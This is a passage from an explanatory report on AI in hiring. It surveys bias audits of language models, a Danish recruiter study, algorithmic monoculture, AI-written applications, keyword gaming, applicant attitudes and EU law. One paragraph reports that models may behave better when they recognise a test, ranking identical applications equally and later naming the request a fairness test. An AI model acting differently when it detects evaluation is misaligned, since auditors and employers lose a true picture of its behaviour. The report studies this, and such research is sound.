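For GPT-3.5, a model from 2023, the gap was 2.1 percentage points in favour of white names, calculated as (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024. The average gap among the employers Kline studied was the same.

Other audits used different tasks. In VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), Jiafu An and colleagues describe having five models score about 361,000 invented résumés from 0 to 100. Karvonen and Marks asked models whether to interview an applicant, first with a simple prompt and then with details about the employer. In *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026), Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues had five models estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in 12 versions that differed in name, pronouns, affiliations and descriptive words. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*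 (2026), Vohra and Ravikiran made 40,726 requests to five recent models for ratings, yes-or-no decisions and rankings in hiring, lending and medical triage.

| Audit | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| VoxDev | Score out of 100 | GPT-3.5 scored women 0.45 points higher than men, and Black men 0.30 points lower than white men |
| Gao and colleagues | Call the applicant, yes or no | GPT-3.5 favoured white names by 2.1 percentage points and men by 1.9; later models showed no clear gap or favoured Black names by up to 3.0 and women by up to 5.8 |
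| Karvonen and Marks | Interview, yes or no, with details about the employer | Gaps of up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female applicants |
| Keita and colleagues | Salary estimate | 1.0 to 2.8 percent higher for men; differences by race less consistent |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | Rating, yes or no, and ranking | No difference between groups that held up after correction for the number of comparisons |

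Small differences in scores can matter near a cut-off. If an employer advanced everyone with at least 80 points, about 35 percent of An's invented applicants would pass. GPT-3.5's bias would raise the chance of passing by 1.7 percentage points for Black women and 1.4 for white women, and lower it by 1.4 for Black men.

### Why the audits disagree

This is partly because the models have changed. In an older study from the University of Washington, three models favoured white-associated names 85 percent of the time and female-associated names only 11 percent of the time. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, instead found a slight preference for women and non-white applicants. They suspect that developers overcorrected for bias after the initial training. Gao's results fit this, since only the oldest of the 14 models significantly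 favoured white names.

But the age of the models can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-3.5 favoured women when An's team asked it for a score and men when Gao's team asked for a yes or no. The answer seems to depend on the question and the rest of the application. A salary estimate may also reflect what men and women earn now, even if the model would invite both to an interview. Keita's versions differed in more than names, describing women as "empathetic" and men as "decisive", for example. Where names, titles and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the salary gap, and the descriptive words for the rest.

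Details about the employer can also bias a model's decisions. The models that Karvonen and Marks tested showed almost no bias when given a simple prompt and an instruction not to discriminate. When the prompt also included Meta's location and a description of its culture, three leading commercial models favoured Black applicants by 6 to 9 percentage points. Asking these models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it returned when the researchers told them to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. An employer could hardly have predicted these changes from the wording of the prompts.

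Even the wording of the job advertisement can affect the scores. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports tests of six models that anyone can download. The models gave women lower recommendations when an advertisement used words associated with assertiveness, and words associated with cooperation partly reversed this effect.

The newest models did best. In Vohra and Ravikiran's test, the gap between Black and white applicants in yes-or-no decisions was 0.2 percentage points, and the true gap could easily be zero. In hiring, they could also rule out a penalty of more than about a twentieth of a place in a ranking of four. Being listed first, which no employer would want to count, gained an applicant about a tenth of a place. That was about twice their largest demographic effect, although the difference could be due to chance.

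This is encouraging, but the hiring tests used only 12 basic résumés and very short prompts. Karvonen and Marks found bias only after they made their prompts more realistic, so the newer models might also show more of it in an employer's system. Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models four copies of an application with different names, the models ranked all four equally. When asked later what the request was for, they usually said it was a test of fairness. The models also ranked copies equally when only a hobby differed, so these ties don't show how they would treat applicants who aren't otherwise identical.

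These audits all used invented applicants, so they show whether a model responds to race or sex, but not whether an employer that uses it selects different groups at similar rates. Those rates depend on who applies, what the employer asks for and how people use the scores. For instance, the software that scored one-way interviews put more women and minority applicants in its top tenth than experienced evaluators did, while a study of four million real applications, discussed in the next section, found racial disparities.

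### Recruiters and a recommender in Denmark

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* directly compared the selection rates of people and software for 58,765 jobs that recruiters at the job site Jobindex handled between April 2023 and July 2025. For each job, a program read the advertisement and recommended 100 people from a database of over 180,000 CVs. Recruiters could use the list or ignore it and search for themselves. Either way, they typically contacted about 20 people, and they didn't see names, photos or gender while searching.

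The researchers divided the share of women selected by the share of men selected, so a ratio of 1 means equal rates.

| Who chose | Women's selection rate ÷ men's |
|---|---|
| The program alone (its top recommendations) | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who ignored the recommendations | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who looked at the recommendations | 0.85 |

The program's figure is hypothetical, because it assumes that Jobindex contacted the top names on the list without anyone checking. On that assumption, the program would fail the four-fifths rule, while both groups of recruiters would narrowly pass. The researchers suggest that the program may have learned from a period when recruiters could still see names and photos. If so, the effect of showing names continued after they were hidden.

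The comparison between the two groups of recruiters is weak because recruiters chose when to use the recommendations and may have ignored them for certain industries or harder jobs. A better comparison uses only the jobs where recruiters looked at the list of recommendations. For those jobs, the program's top choices had a ratio of 0.71, and the people recruiters contacted had a ratio of 0.85. Recruiters improved the balance both when they picked from the list (0.79) and when they searched for more people afterward (0.88).

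This seems to conflict with the experiments in which people followed biased recommendations. But those participants had to choose from a fixed set of applicants, while Jobindex's recruiters could look for others elsewhere. A recruiter who can add people has a better chance of correcting a one-sided list than one who can only approve or reject it.

The ratio compares all the women in the database with all the men, whether or not they suited the jobs on offer, so a ratio below 1 doesn't prove that anyone discriminated. A month with many openings for electricians, for example, would lower it. But the mix of jobs probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Recruiters contacted women at a higher rate than men in only 13 of 87 fields. Even in childcare, where women had 64 percent of the CVs, men were more likely to hear from a recruiter.

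Nobody knows how many of these people got the jobs or how well they did them. The study shows that the recruiters produced more balanced lists than this program, which Jobindex never retrained during the 27 months. It doesn't show that their lists were better, or that another program would have done worse than the recruiters.

### Is a model easier to correct than a person?

Defenders of automation can still argue that bias is easier to measure and correct in a model than in a person. The argument about measurement is strong. If an employer contacts 24 percent of applicants, a tester needs about 14,000 fictitious applications to have a good chance of detecting a two-point gap. The insurer would need 14 years to receive that many at its usual rate, and its recruiters would change in that time. Even with 83,000 applications, Kline and colleagues could confidently identify only 23 companies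 that discriminated against Black applicants. Someone testing a model can send it the same number of applications in days and repeat the test after the model changes.

Correcting the bias is harder. Karvonen and Marks tried four different instructions telling the model not to discriminate, but the instructions didn't work reliably once they added realistic details. They also examined 63 résumés for which one model's decision changed with the applicant's apparent race or sex, and none of the model's explanations mentioned race or sex. In Singapore, asking models to give reasons slightly increased the average gap between groups.

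Karvonen and Marks had more success by changing what happens inside the model. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers as it works. They gave the model examples that differed in race and averaged the numbers for each group. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, u, along which the model's numbers shift when the person's race changes. For each new application, they then adjusted the numbers:

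corrected numbers = original numbers − (position along u − midpoint between the groups) × u

This puts every applicant at the same midpoint on the line associated with race and leaves the other numbers unchanged. The researchers did the same for sex. In the four models they corrected, the gaps usually fell below 1 percentage point and were always below 2.5. The correction also worked when a college was the only clue to race, although the examples had not included colleges. The models' scores on a test of general knowledge fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 percentage points.

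An employer needs several things to do this in practice:

- **Access to the model.** The correction changes numbers inside the model, so an employer that only receives a score from a vendor can't make it. It has to rely on the vendor.
- **A test of the system as it is used.** That includes the real prompt, job advertisements and cut-off, and the employer has to repeat the test when any of them changes. Vohra and Ravikiran recommend asking the question in several formats and planting a known bias to check that the test can find it.
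- **Careful comparisons.** In one of their own checks, Black applicants seemed to do 0.32 points worse, but the two groups had received different applications. Once they compared like with like, the difference fell to 0.01.
- **Data on race and sex.** Jobindex stopped asking people for their gender in 2021 so that recruiters couldn't take it into account. As a result, the researchers later had to guess it from first names to measure whether women were getting fewer contacts.

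Employers can sometimes reduce human bias without software. In Kline's experiment, racial gaps were much smaller at companies where calls to applicants came from a few central phone numbers. This suggests that part of the benefit people expect from software may come from having one procedure instead of hundreds of managers each using their own, though it doesn't prove that centralising recruitment reduces discrimination.

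A correction for race and sex also leaves the employer's own rules in place, so the six-month rule could still reject more women than men. If people with gaps do the job as well as others, dropping the rule would bring men's and women's selection rates closer together without making the insurer's hires worse.

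## What happens when many employers use the same system and applicants use AI too?

So far we have considered the insurer in isolation, but it competes with other insurers for good applicants, who can each take only one job. If these insurers all buy the same program, they will all make the same mistakes. Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many employers rely on the same or similar screening systems. Applicants also respond to the software by applying for more jobs and having AI write their applications.

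### How a better ranking can leave two employers worse off

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, studied a model of two firms that each want to hire one person from the same group of applicants. Each firm can use its own recruiter's ranking or one from a shared algorithm. The recruiters make their mistakes independently. The algorithm is more accurate than either recruiter, but it gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked applicant who is still available.

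In an invented example with three applicants, the billing clerk would be worth $10,000 a year more to either of two insurers than the weakest applicant, and the second-best applicant would be worth $1,000 more. The only possible ranking mistake is putting the clerk last. Each insurer's recruiter makes this mistake 20 percent of the time, and the shared software makes it 10 percent of the time. The table shows the average value of one insurer's hire.

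| | Other insurer uses its recruiter | Other insurer uses the software |
|---|---|---|
| This insurer uses its recruiter | $5,300 | $4,950 |
| This insurer uses the software | $5,850 | $5,000 |

Each insurer does better with the software, whatever the other does. Both therefore use it and get $5,000 each, although they would have got $5,300 each with their less accurate recruiters. With two recruiters, the clerk goes without a job only if both overlook her, which happens 4 percent of the time (0.20 × 0.20). With shared software, she goes without one 10 percent of the time, because both insurers use the same ranking and so make the same mistake. The software would have to be right 96 percent of the time to do as well as two independent recruiters who are each right 80 percent of the time.

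The effect of sharing a ranking depends on the kind of mistake made. If the only mistake is to put the weakest applicant first, sharing helps, because only one insurer can hire that person. Two independent recruiters would lead to that bad hire 36 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for a shared ranking that was no more accurate. In these examples, shared software does harm when it makes everyone overlook the same good applicant.

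Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that the paradox can occur whenever two conditions hold. First, when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's first choice must still be better on average than its second. Second, the firm that hires second must do better when its competitor uses a less accurate ranking. Under these conditions, there is always some algorithm more accurate than the recruiters that both firms will choose, even though both would be better off without it. The conditions don't always hold, and under one standard model of errors, sharing an algorithm does no harm. The losses in the paper's examples are small, about 4 percent of the value of the hires in one case and 0.2 percent in another with three firms. If the algorithm is much more accurate than the recruiters, both firms gain from sharing it.

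Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) proved in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that when each firm chooses the method that suits it best, the total value of the hires is at least half of what the best combination of methods would achieve. This holds for any number of firms, as long as no applicant has a negative value and each method is more likely to rank any two applicants correctly than incorrectly. (The 2021 model is by a different Kleinberg, Jon.)

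The proof starts with the people whom the firms would hire under the best combination of methods. If competitors have already hired people who account for at least half of that group's total value, then the actual total is at least half of the best possible. Otherwise, more than half of the value is still available, and firms could get it by switching methods. If no firm wants to switch, their current hires must already be worth at least that much. Few employers would find a guarantee of half reassuring, but it covers the worst case, and typical losses may be much smaller.

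Employers can also reduce the loss if they don't all pursue the same people. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) shows that firms with a shared score can do much better by using it strategically than by all interviewing the top scorers. An insurer that expects to lose its first choices to bigger companies might do better to interview people slightly further down the list.

### Does shared software leave more people without jobs?

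Critics of monoculture worry mostly about applicants. They fear that if every insurer uses the program that underrates the billing clerk, none will hire her. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that sharing a program doesn't increase the number of people without jobs. With 100 applicants for 90 jobs, ten people miss out whether the employers use one program or 90. An applicant rejected by one employer can also still be hired by another, because once the first employer has hired its top choice, its second choice becomes the next employer's top choice.

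This reply is convincing if employers fill their posts with the best people still available, but less so if they reject everyone below a fixed score and leave posts empty, as the organisation that hired teachers in Ghana did. Hedden and Raghavan answer that using different software across employers would then help only by filling more jobs, and that there is no evidence it would reduce unemployment much.

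Even if the number of people who fail to find work stays the same, it matters whether they are the same people every time. Suppose one worker in ten fails to find a job each year. If each year's result is independent of the last, one worker in 1,000 will fail three years in a row. If every employer uses the same unchanging score, as many as one in ten could. Those workers will also have long gaps in their employment, and many employers screen out applicants with such gaps.

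Hedden and Raghavan describe a remedy from the philosopher Kathleen Creel, who wants individual firms to randomise some of their screening. This needn't cost much when there are plenty of applicants. In the earlier example, tossing a coin over each application cost the insurer only about $800 per post.

Hedden and Raghavan accept one objection to monoculture, which is that several different programs contain more information than a single program of the same quality and are more likely to give unfamiliar types of applicant a chance. A vendor could keep most of this advantage by combining several programs into one score, but it is unclear whether that would be practical.

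### Four million applications through one vendor

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when real employers use the same vendor to assess applicants. It uses records of 4,197,168 applications that about 3.4 million people made to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. All the applicants went through pymetrics, a company that assesses people with online games.

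Applicants play 12 or 16 games that measure traits such as willingness to take risks, processing speed, trust and planning. For each position, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current staff in that role from random people in the pymetrics database. The model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1 and labels those above 0.5 "recommend". On average, the models recommended 58.2 percent of the applicants for a position.

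An applicant therefore does well by playing like the current staff. The employer chooses which employees serve as examples, so it could pick its best performers. But the study had no data on how well anyone did the job, so it can't show whether the scores predict performance.

Twelve of the games are the same for every position, and pymetrics reuses an applicant's results for 330 days. If the billing clerk plays badly because her child was ill the night before, the same results will count against her at every pymetrics client for most of a year. Some clients also shared models, with 42 used for positions at more than one company.

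Bommasani and colleagues treat "do not recommend" as a rejection. This is reasonable because the average position attracted 2,404 applications and nobody was likely to read them all. But the data don't include final hiring decisions, and employers used the recommendations in different ways.

### A racial gap that disappears in the total

The recommendations pass the four-fifths rule when all positions are pooled. The models recommended 58.3 percent of white applicants and 52.5 percent of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. But when each position is analyzed separately, 82 of the 772 positions with enough data (10.6 percent) show adverse impact against Black applicants, and 47 of 883 (5.3 percent) show it against Asian applicants. About 26 percent of applications from Black applicants and 15 percent of those from Asian applicants went to positions with adverse impact against the applicant's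 own group.

These invented figures show how pooling can hide a gap:

| Position | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 600 of 1,000 | 500 of 1,000 | 0.83 |
| Finance | 400 of 1,000 | 600 of 1,000 | 0.67 |
| Both together | 1,000 of 2,000 | 1,100 of 2,000 | 0.91 |

The finance position clearly fails the rule, but the total passes. A Black applicant who wants the finance job gains nothing from the higher rate in the warehouse.

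Bommasani and colleagues corrected for the number of positions they tested. Without that correction, 17.6 percent of positions would have shown adverse impact against Black applicants. They calculate that about 40,800 more applications from Black and Asian applicants would have passed if the models for the affected positions had recommended every group at the rate of the most successful one. These gaps remained even though the games don't use names and pymetrics tries to remove such gaps from each model. The gaps don't prove that the models predict performance badly or that any employer broke the law. Only about 40 percent of applicants reported their race, so the true number of affected positions could be higher.

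### Rejected everywhere

Of the people who applied to four positions, 10 percent got no recommendations, as did 4 percent of those who applied to ten. As a rough comparison, if every model had rejected 41.8 percent of applicants and the decisions had been unrelated, the figures would have been about 3 percent and 0.02 percent. The researchers made a more careful comparison using each position's actual rejection rate, and also found that significantly more people were rejected everywhere they applied than chance would produce.

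The 4 percent figure is based on only 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions, about 20 of whom got no recommendation. These 522 applicants may also be unusual, because people who find a good job stop applying, so those who reach a tenth application are more likely to have failed at the first nine.

A simulation avoids this problem. The researchers had pymetrics score a random sample of applicants for jobs they had never applied for, which gave results for 939 people on 495 models. Each person would have received at least 52 recommendations. But nobody applies for every job, so the researchers also drew jobs at random from a more realistic set for each person, limited to jobs that shared applicants with the ones the person had chosen. People would have to apply to 25 of these jobs to bring the chance of being rejected for all of them below 0.1 percent, compared with 10 if the models'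 decisions were independent. But a recommendation only makes it likely that a recruiter will consider the application.

These results show that the models tend to agree, but agreement isn't necessarily a mistake. Strong applicants do well at most employers and weak ones do badly, even when the employers share nothing. Suppose half of all applicants have a 20 percent chance of rejection at each employer and the other half have a 60 percent chance. If everyone applies to four employers that decide separately, 6.6 percent of applicants would fail at all four. If every applicant had the average 40 percent chance of rejection instead, only 2.6 percent would.

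Bommasani and colleagues point out that in an experiment by Kline and colleagues, the share of fictitious applicants rejected by every employer was about what chance predicts. But Kline and colleagues had designed the résumés to be about equally attractive, so the experiment included no weak applicants for every employer to turn down. The comparison therefore can't show how often human recruiters reject the same real people. To measure the harm from sharing a vendor, researchers would need to know which of the rejected applicants could have done the job.

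### More applications for the same jobs

Someone who needs 25 applications to be safe has a good reason to let AI write them. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, cite a LinkedIn report that job applications rose 45 percent in a year, and many people think AI is a major cause. On Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short projects, employers receive around 60 applications within a few minutes, according to Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*

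Each applicant gains by sending more applications, but the number of jobs stays the same. If everyone applies for three times as many jobs, each application is about a third as likely to succeed, and employers have three times as many applications to assess.

More applications make cheap screening more attractive, even if it is less accurate. If the insurer received 3,000 applications from equally good people instead of 1,000, it could accept a fall in validity of about 0.13, rather than 0.05, and still break even over one year. It could therefore reasonably buy software that it would have turned down before. If that software rejects a larger number of capable people, they will have to send even more applications, and other employers will face the same pressure. The ICO did find that British employers used automated tools mainly for early-career jobs and jobs that attract many applicants.

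### When every cover letter is good

Before AI, a good cover letter was informative partly because it took effort to write. Someone who understood the job could quickly explain why they suited it. Others had to work harder, and few would do that for a job they didn't much want. Economists call such a letter a signal.

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) measured how much employers valued tailored applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com. They used a language model to rate how well each application addressed the particular job. Before AI writing tools became common, a one-standard-deviation increase in tailoring improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as lowering the bid by $26, when bids ranged from $30 to $250. Tailoring was useful to employers because it predicted effort, which in turn predicted whether the worker would complete the job successfully. After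 the tools spread, employers gave tailoring much less weight, and it no longer predicted success.

Galdin and Silbert then simulated a market in which applications reveal nothing about ability. Employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19 percent less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14 percent more often. Employers gained slightly, because wages fell by 5 percent, which more than made up for the weaker hires. Workers' total gains from the market fell by 4 percent. The simulation assumes that employers find nothing to replace cover letters, so it probably overstates the damage.

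Cui and colleagues studied how employers reacted after Freelancer.com gave members on certain paid plans a tool that writes a cover letter with one click. They analysed 5.8 million applications from before and after the tool's launch in April 2023. They measured tailoring by how many words a letter shared with the job description, giving rarer words more weight. Using the tool raised this measure by 1.3 standard deviations, and people who had written the most generic letters improved the most.

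After the launch, the link between tailoring and getting a reply from the employer weakened by 52 percent, and the link between tailoring and getting an offer disappeared. Employers relied more on workers' reputation scores, which summarise reviews of their past jobs. The link between these scores and replies strengthened by 22 percent.

People who didn't use the tool also lost some of the benefit of a good letter. The link between tailoring and replies fell by 36 percent for their letters and by 70 percent for letters written with the tool. Employers couldn't see who had used it, so they trusted all tailored letters less. Some of the letters written without the tool may also have come from ChatGPT.

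Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, wages or completed jobs, unlike in the simulation. But their data end five months after the launch, and workers used the tool for only 17 percent of applications in that period.

The shift towards reputation is bad for newcomers. The billing clerk has no record in insurance, so a letter was her best chance to explain how much billing and claims work have in common. Employers now have less reason to be impressed by a good letter, even if she wrote it herself.

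*Labor market signals* (2026) reports that AI improved weaker applicants' letters the most but didn't get these applicants more interviews, because it mainly improved standard passages that recruiters care little about. When recruiters learned that applicants were using AI, they put more value on good letters written by people.

### When AI makes an application more informative

AI can also help employers tell applicants apart. Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, describe an application with this equation:

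quality of application = effort + expertise + boost from AI + noise

How well an employer can tell experts from beginners when applicants use AI depends on which group it helps more. Suppose that without AI, an expert's letter scores 8 points and a beginner's 4, give or take some luck. If AI adds 2 points to both, the employer can tell them apart as easily as before. If it adds nothing to the expert's letter and 3 points to the beginner's, the difference shrinks to 1 point, and luck will often reverse the order. If it adds 4 points to the expert's letter and 1 to the beginner's, the difference grows to 7.

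The employer's average error depends on ρ, the correlation between applicants' expertise and the quality of their applications:

average squared error = (1 − ρ²) × variance of expertise

If AI lowers this correlation from 0.7 to 0.5, for example, the average squared error rises from 51 to 75 percent of the variance.

The researchers tested the idea with job applicants and entrepreneurs who wrote pitches with or without access to ChatGPT. Employers and investors then judged the writers' expertise, which the researchers already knew. With ChatGPT, the pitches were better but more alike, and the evaluators' errors grew by 4 to 9 percent. The evaluators also wanted 6 to 9 percent more information from other, more expensive sources, such as background checks.

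The opposite happened with writers from non-English-speaking countries. AI helped the experts among them much more than the others, and evaluators judged them more accurately. Weak English had probably hidden some of what these experts knew. An employer that bans AI-written applications could therefore lose useful information about people who know the work but don't write English well.

### The same CV, ten different scores

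Software may react to AI-written applications differently than people do. *Humanless Resources?*, published by the campaign group Privacy International in July 2026, reports tests of two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria. The group posted ten identical advertisements for a legal officer and sent the same CV to each. Talenteria's scores ranged from 5.5 to 7.23 out of 10. If the pass mark were 6, the same person would get an interview for some of these jobs but not others. When applicants for this job repeated the same scripted answers in Talenteria's AI interviews, the scores ranged from 4.9 to 6.0. Manatal was more consistent and gave the same score to eight of ten identical applications for a technologist's job.

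Random variation in scores is less likely than a shared mistake to shut the same person out everywhere, because someone who scores low at one employer may score higher at the next. But it makes scores less valid and removes the consistency that helps formulas do better than recruiters. An employer could reduce the problem cheaply by having the software score each CV several times and averaging the results. If the errors are independent, averaging nine scores cuts the typical random error to a third. Averaging doesn't correct a mistake that the software makes every time.

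Talenteria (2026) acknowledged that AI scores may vary somewhat, but said that qualified people also judge the same CV differently. The company told Privacy International that it has since moved to a newer model and now lets recruiters override the scores.

Both platforms also gave higher scores to CVs written by ChatGPT. On Talenteria, the highest score for an AI-written CV was 3.67 points above the lowest for a human-written one. The AI-written CVs did better even though they contained unfilled placeholders, including one for the applicant's degree.

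Privacy International's *Technical Annex* (2026) explains that two staff members wrote bare-bones CVs listing their education and work experience, then pasted the whole job advertisement into ChatGPT to produce the other versions. The AI-written CVs repeated much of the advertisement, and this alone might explain their higher scores, so the result doesn't prove that the software prefers AI's writing style. A better test would compare human and AI versions with the same facts and keywords. The group also used free trials and only two people's CVs, so the results don't show how common the problem is. But an applicant who knew about these results would have good reason to paste the advertisement into ChatGPT too.

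### Why a published keyword is easy to game

A search for a phrase is the easiest filter to defeat, because anyone can add two words to a résumé, whether or not they can do the job. Suppose 300 of the insurer's 1,000 applicants could do the job well and, in the filter's favor, that "insurance claims" appears on 60 percent of their résumés and 20 percent of the others. Suppose the insurer then publishes the rule.

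| Share of applicants without the phrase who add it | Capable applicants who pass | Others who pass | Share of those passing who are capable |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 180 | 140 | 56% |
| Half | 240 | 420 | 36% |
| All | 300 | 700 | 30% |

Once every applicant adds the phrase, the filter rejects no one. It is arguably worse when only half add it, because the filter still rejects 60 capable people who hadn't heard about the rule or didn't want to exaggerate their experience. Applicants have even more reason to game the rule if many employers use it, since one change to a résumé works at all of them. Keeping the rule secret won't help much if the phrase is in the job advertisement, because an AI writing tool will probably copy it into the résumé.

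Strict matching can also penalize an honest answer. Privacy International set up a question about programming languages on the Talenteria platform, with the expected answer "Java, C++, C#, Python, Javascript". An applicant who listed Rust, JavaScript, C++, Python and SQL received one star out of four and the label "No match". The stated reasons were that Java and C# were missing and that the answer included languages not on the list. An applicant who claimed all five languages would presumably have passed. Talenteria replied that it intends such questions for strict requirements, such as a licence or permission to work in a country.

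An employer can safely publish a requirement like that, because it can check the documents before anyone starts work. It can also publish a rule if people have to learn something useful to meet it. The insurer could announce that all applicants will have to find the errors in a sample claim. People who practise for this test will get better at the job, which isn't true of people who add a phrase to their résumés. But the insurer would have to supervise the test, or applicants could have an AI find the errors for them.

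## Do applicants and the law accept a decision made without a person?

In its calculations so far, the insurer has assumed that applicants accept any screening it chooses and that nobody sues. If people refuse to apply, the insurer has fewer to choose from. Audits, lawsuits and legally required reviews could also use up some or all of the $25,000 it saves through cheaper screening.

Some of these costs are higher per applicant for small employers. If a yearly audit of the software costs $10,000, that is $10 per applicant for the insurer but $1 for a graduate scheme with 10,000 applicants.

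### What people say

In a YouGov (2026) poll of 4,926 adults in Britain, 64 percent said it was unacceptable for employers to use AI "to help narrow down job applicants for roles", according to TechRadar's *Workers are hitting back at employer plans to use AI*. About 30 percent of people in middle-class households found it acceptable, compared with 20 percent in working-class ones.

The question didn't specify whether a person would check the results, so the answers don't show how many people object specifically to software deciding alone. Some of the opposition may be to impersonal hiring in general, since 70 percent in the same poll preferred a face-to-face interview to a video call.

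In an older poll of Americans, the Pew Research Center asked about the final decision separately. The Hill's *Americans Don’t Want AI To Decide If They Get A Job* reported in 2023 that 41 percent opposed using AI to review applications, while 71 percent opposed letting it make the final hiring decision and only 7 percent were in favour. Two-thirds said they wouldn't want to apply to an employer that used AI to help make hiring decisions.

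### Do people want a person only to catch mistakes?

People may want a person to make the decision because a person could correct the software's mistakes. They may also feel entitled to a person's judgment even if the result is the same. If they care only about mistakes, an employer can satisfy them with better software.

In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) showed 1,919 American job seekers eight pairs of hiring systems each and asked which system in each pair they would rather face. The researchers randomly varied who made the decision, what share of qualified applicants the system wrongly rejected (10, 20 or 30 percent) and which safeguards it offered, so that they could measure how much each feature changed a system's chance of being chosen.

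| Change to the system | Increase in its chance of being chosen |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a person decides, instead of AI deciding alone | 28.7 points |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30 to 10 percent | 28.5 points |
| AI screens first and a person decides among the rest, instead of AI deciding alone | 25.7 points |
| Applicants can have a person review a rejection | 15.6 points |
| Applicants can ask for a person from the start | 12.9 points |
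| Applicants get a meaningful explanation | 12.8 points |
| The system has an independent bias audit | 6.8 points |

Having a person decide was worth about as much to these job seekers as cutting wrongful rejections by two-thirds.

In the experiment, offering an appeal raised a system's chance of being chosen by about 16 points whatever its error rate, and the researchers could rule out a change of more than 3 points in that effect across the range of error rates. This suggests that participants did not value an appeal only because it corrects mistakes, since they would then have valued it more when the system made more of them. If they expected an appeal to reverse half of all wrongful rejections, it would cut a qualified applicant's risk from 10 to 5 percent with the best system and from 30 to 15 percent with the worst. Each percentage point off the error rate raised a system's chance of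 being chosen by about 1.4 points, so the appeal should have added roughly 7 points for the best system and 21 for the worst.

The preference for a human decision didn't grow with the error rate either. It was 28.5 points when the system wrongly rejected 10 percent of qualified applicants and 23.9 points when it wrongly rejected 30 percent.

Wang and colleagues conclude that people value these procedures partly for their own sake, perhaps because they see them as a sign that the employer respects applicants. But even people who cared only about mistakes might not value appeals more when the software is worse, because they may expect an employer with bad software to handle appeals badly too. The safeguards in the experiment also required no time or effort from applicants, and nobody could turn down both systems.

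### What people do when money is at stake

*Human–AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency* (Irlenbusch, Rau and Rilke, 2026) reports an experiment run at the University of Cologne in which avoiding AI could cost people money, whereas picking a system on a screen has no consequences. In the experiment, 1,191 people in Britain wrote a short application for an imaginary job doing sums. Each person could then take a guaranteed £4 or compete with three others for £16, which went to the highest-scoring application. The average chance of winning was one in four, so for a typical person competing was also worth £4 on average.

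Everyone made this choice four times, once for each way of scoring the applications. The AI was GPT-4o, a language model from 2024.

| Who scored the applications | Men who applied | Women who applied |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 33.1% | 33.4% |
| A person who had seen GPT-4o's score | 32.4% | 31.0% |
| GPT-4o, after seeing a person's score | 31.0% | 29.8% |
| GPT-4o | 30.0% | 28.8% |

Applications fell by about 12 percent overall when GPT-4o alone scored them. The fall was slightly larger for women, but that difference could be due to chance. Applications also fell when a person made the decision with GPT-4o's advice, but those declines could be due to chance too.

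Most of the people put off by automated scoring had earlier in the experiment chosen a fixed payment for each correct sum over a contest. Among women who had made that choice, the share applying fell from 23.4 to 19.2 percent, although GPT-4o gave this group the highest scores. Competitive men kept applying whoever did the scoring, and those who applied tended to have worse chances than those who didn't, especially when a person did the scoring. An employer that announces automated scoring could therefore lose some modest people its software would have rated highly, while overconfident people keep applying.

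But women don't always avoid AI. Irlenbusch and colleagues cite field research from the technology sector in which the prospect of AI assessment more than doubled women's share of the top applicants. Women who expect recruiters to be prejudiced may think software would assess them more fairly.

Even so, people object to AI in hiring much more often than they avoid it. Most of the call-centre applicants in the Philippines, for example, picked the AI when they could choose their interviewer. But 30 percent of British job seekers surveyed by the recruiting-software company Greenhouse said they had left a hiring process because of an AI interview, according to HR Grapevine's *Making a bad system worse* (2026).

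The insurer's loss depends heavily on whether applicants stay away as often as they say they would. Assume again that its selection method has a validity of 0.30 and that SDy is $10,000. If 12 percent of its 1,000 applicants stayed away, and they were no better than the rest, the average standard score of its 20 hires would fall from 2.42 to about 2.38, which would cost the insurer less than $3,000 a year. If 66 percent stayed away, as Pew's poll suggests, the score would fall to about 1.99, and the insurer would lose about $26,000 a year, slightly more than it saves.

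The smaller figure is probably closer to the truth, but it doesn't mean the other applicants approve. People who need a job may apply to an employer whose methods they consider wrong. On five-point scales, the job seekers in Wang's experiment averaged 3.24 for intention to apply to employers that use AI in hiring, but 2.85 for belief that using it is legitimate.

### What EU law allows

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, is its closest rule to a ban on solely automated decisions. It gives people a qualified right not to be subject to such decisions, and rights to human intervention and to contest the result. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes it as a general ban with exceptions, such as when the decision is necessary for a contract or the person has given explicit consent.

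The exceptions for necessity and consent don't fit hiring very well. An insurer whose recruiters used to read every application can hardly argue that it needs software to decide, although an employer with 10,000 applications has a better case. Consent doesn't mean much if applicants believe they will be rejected for refusing.

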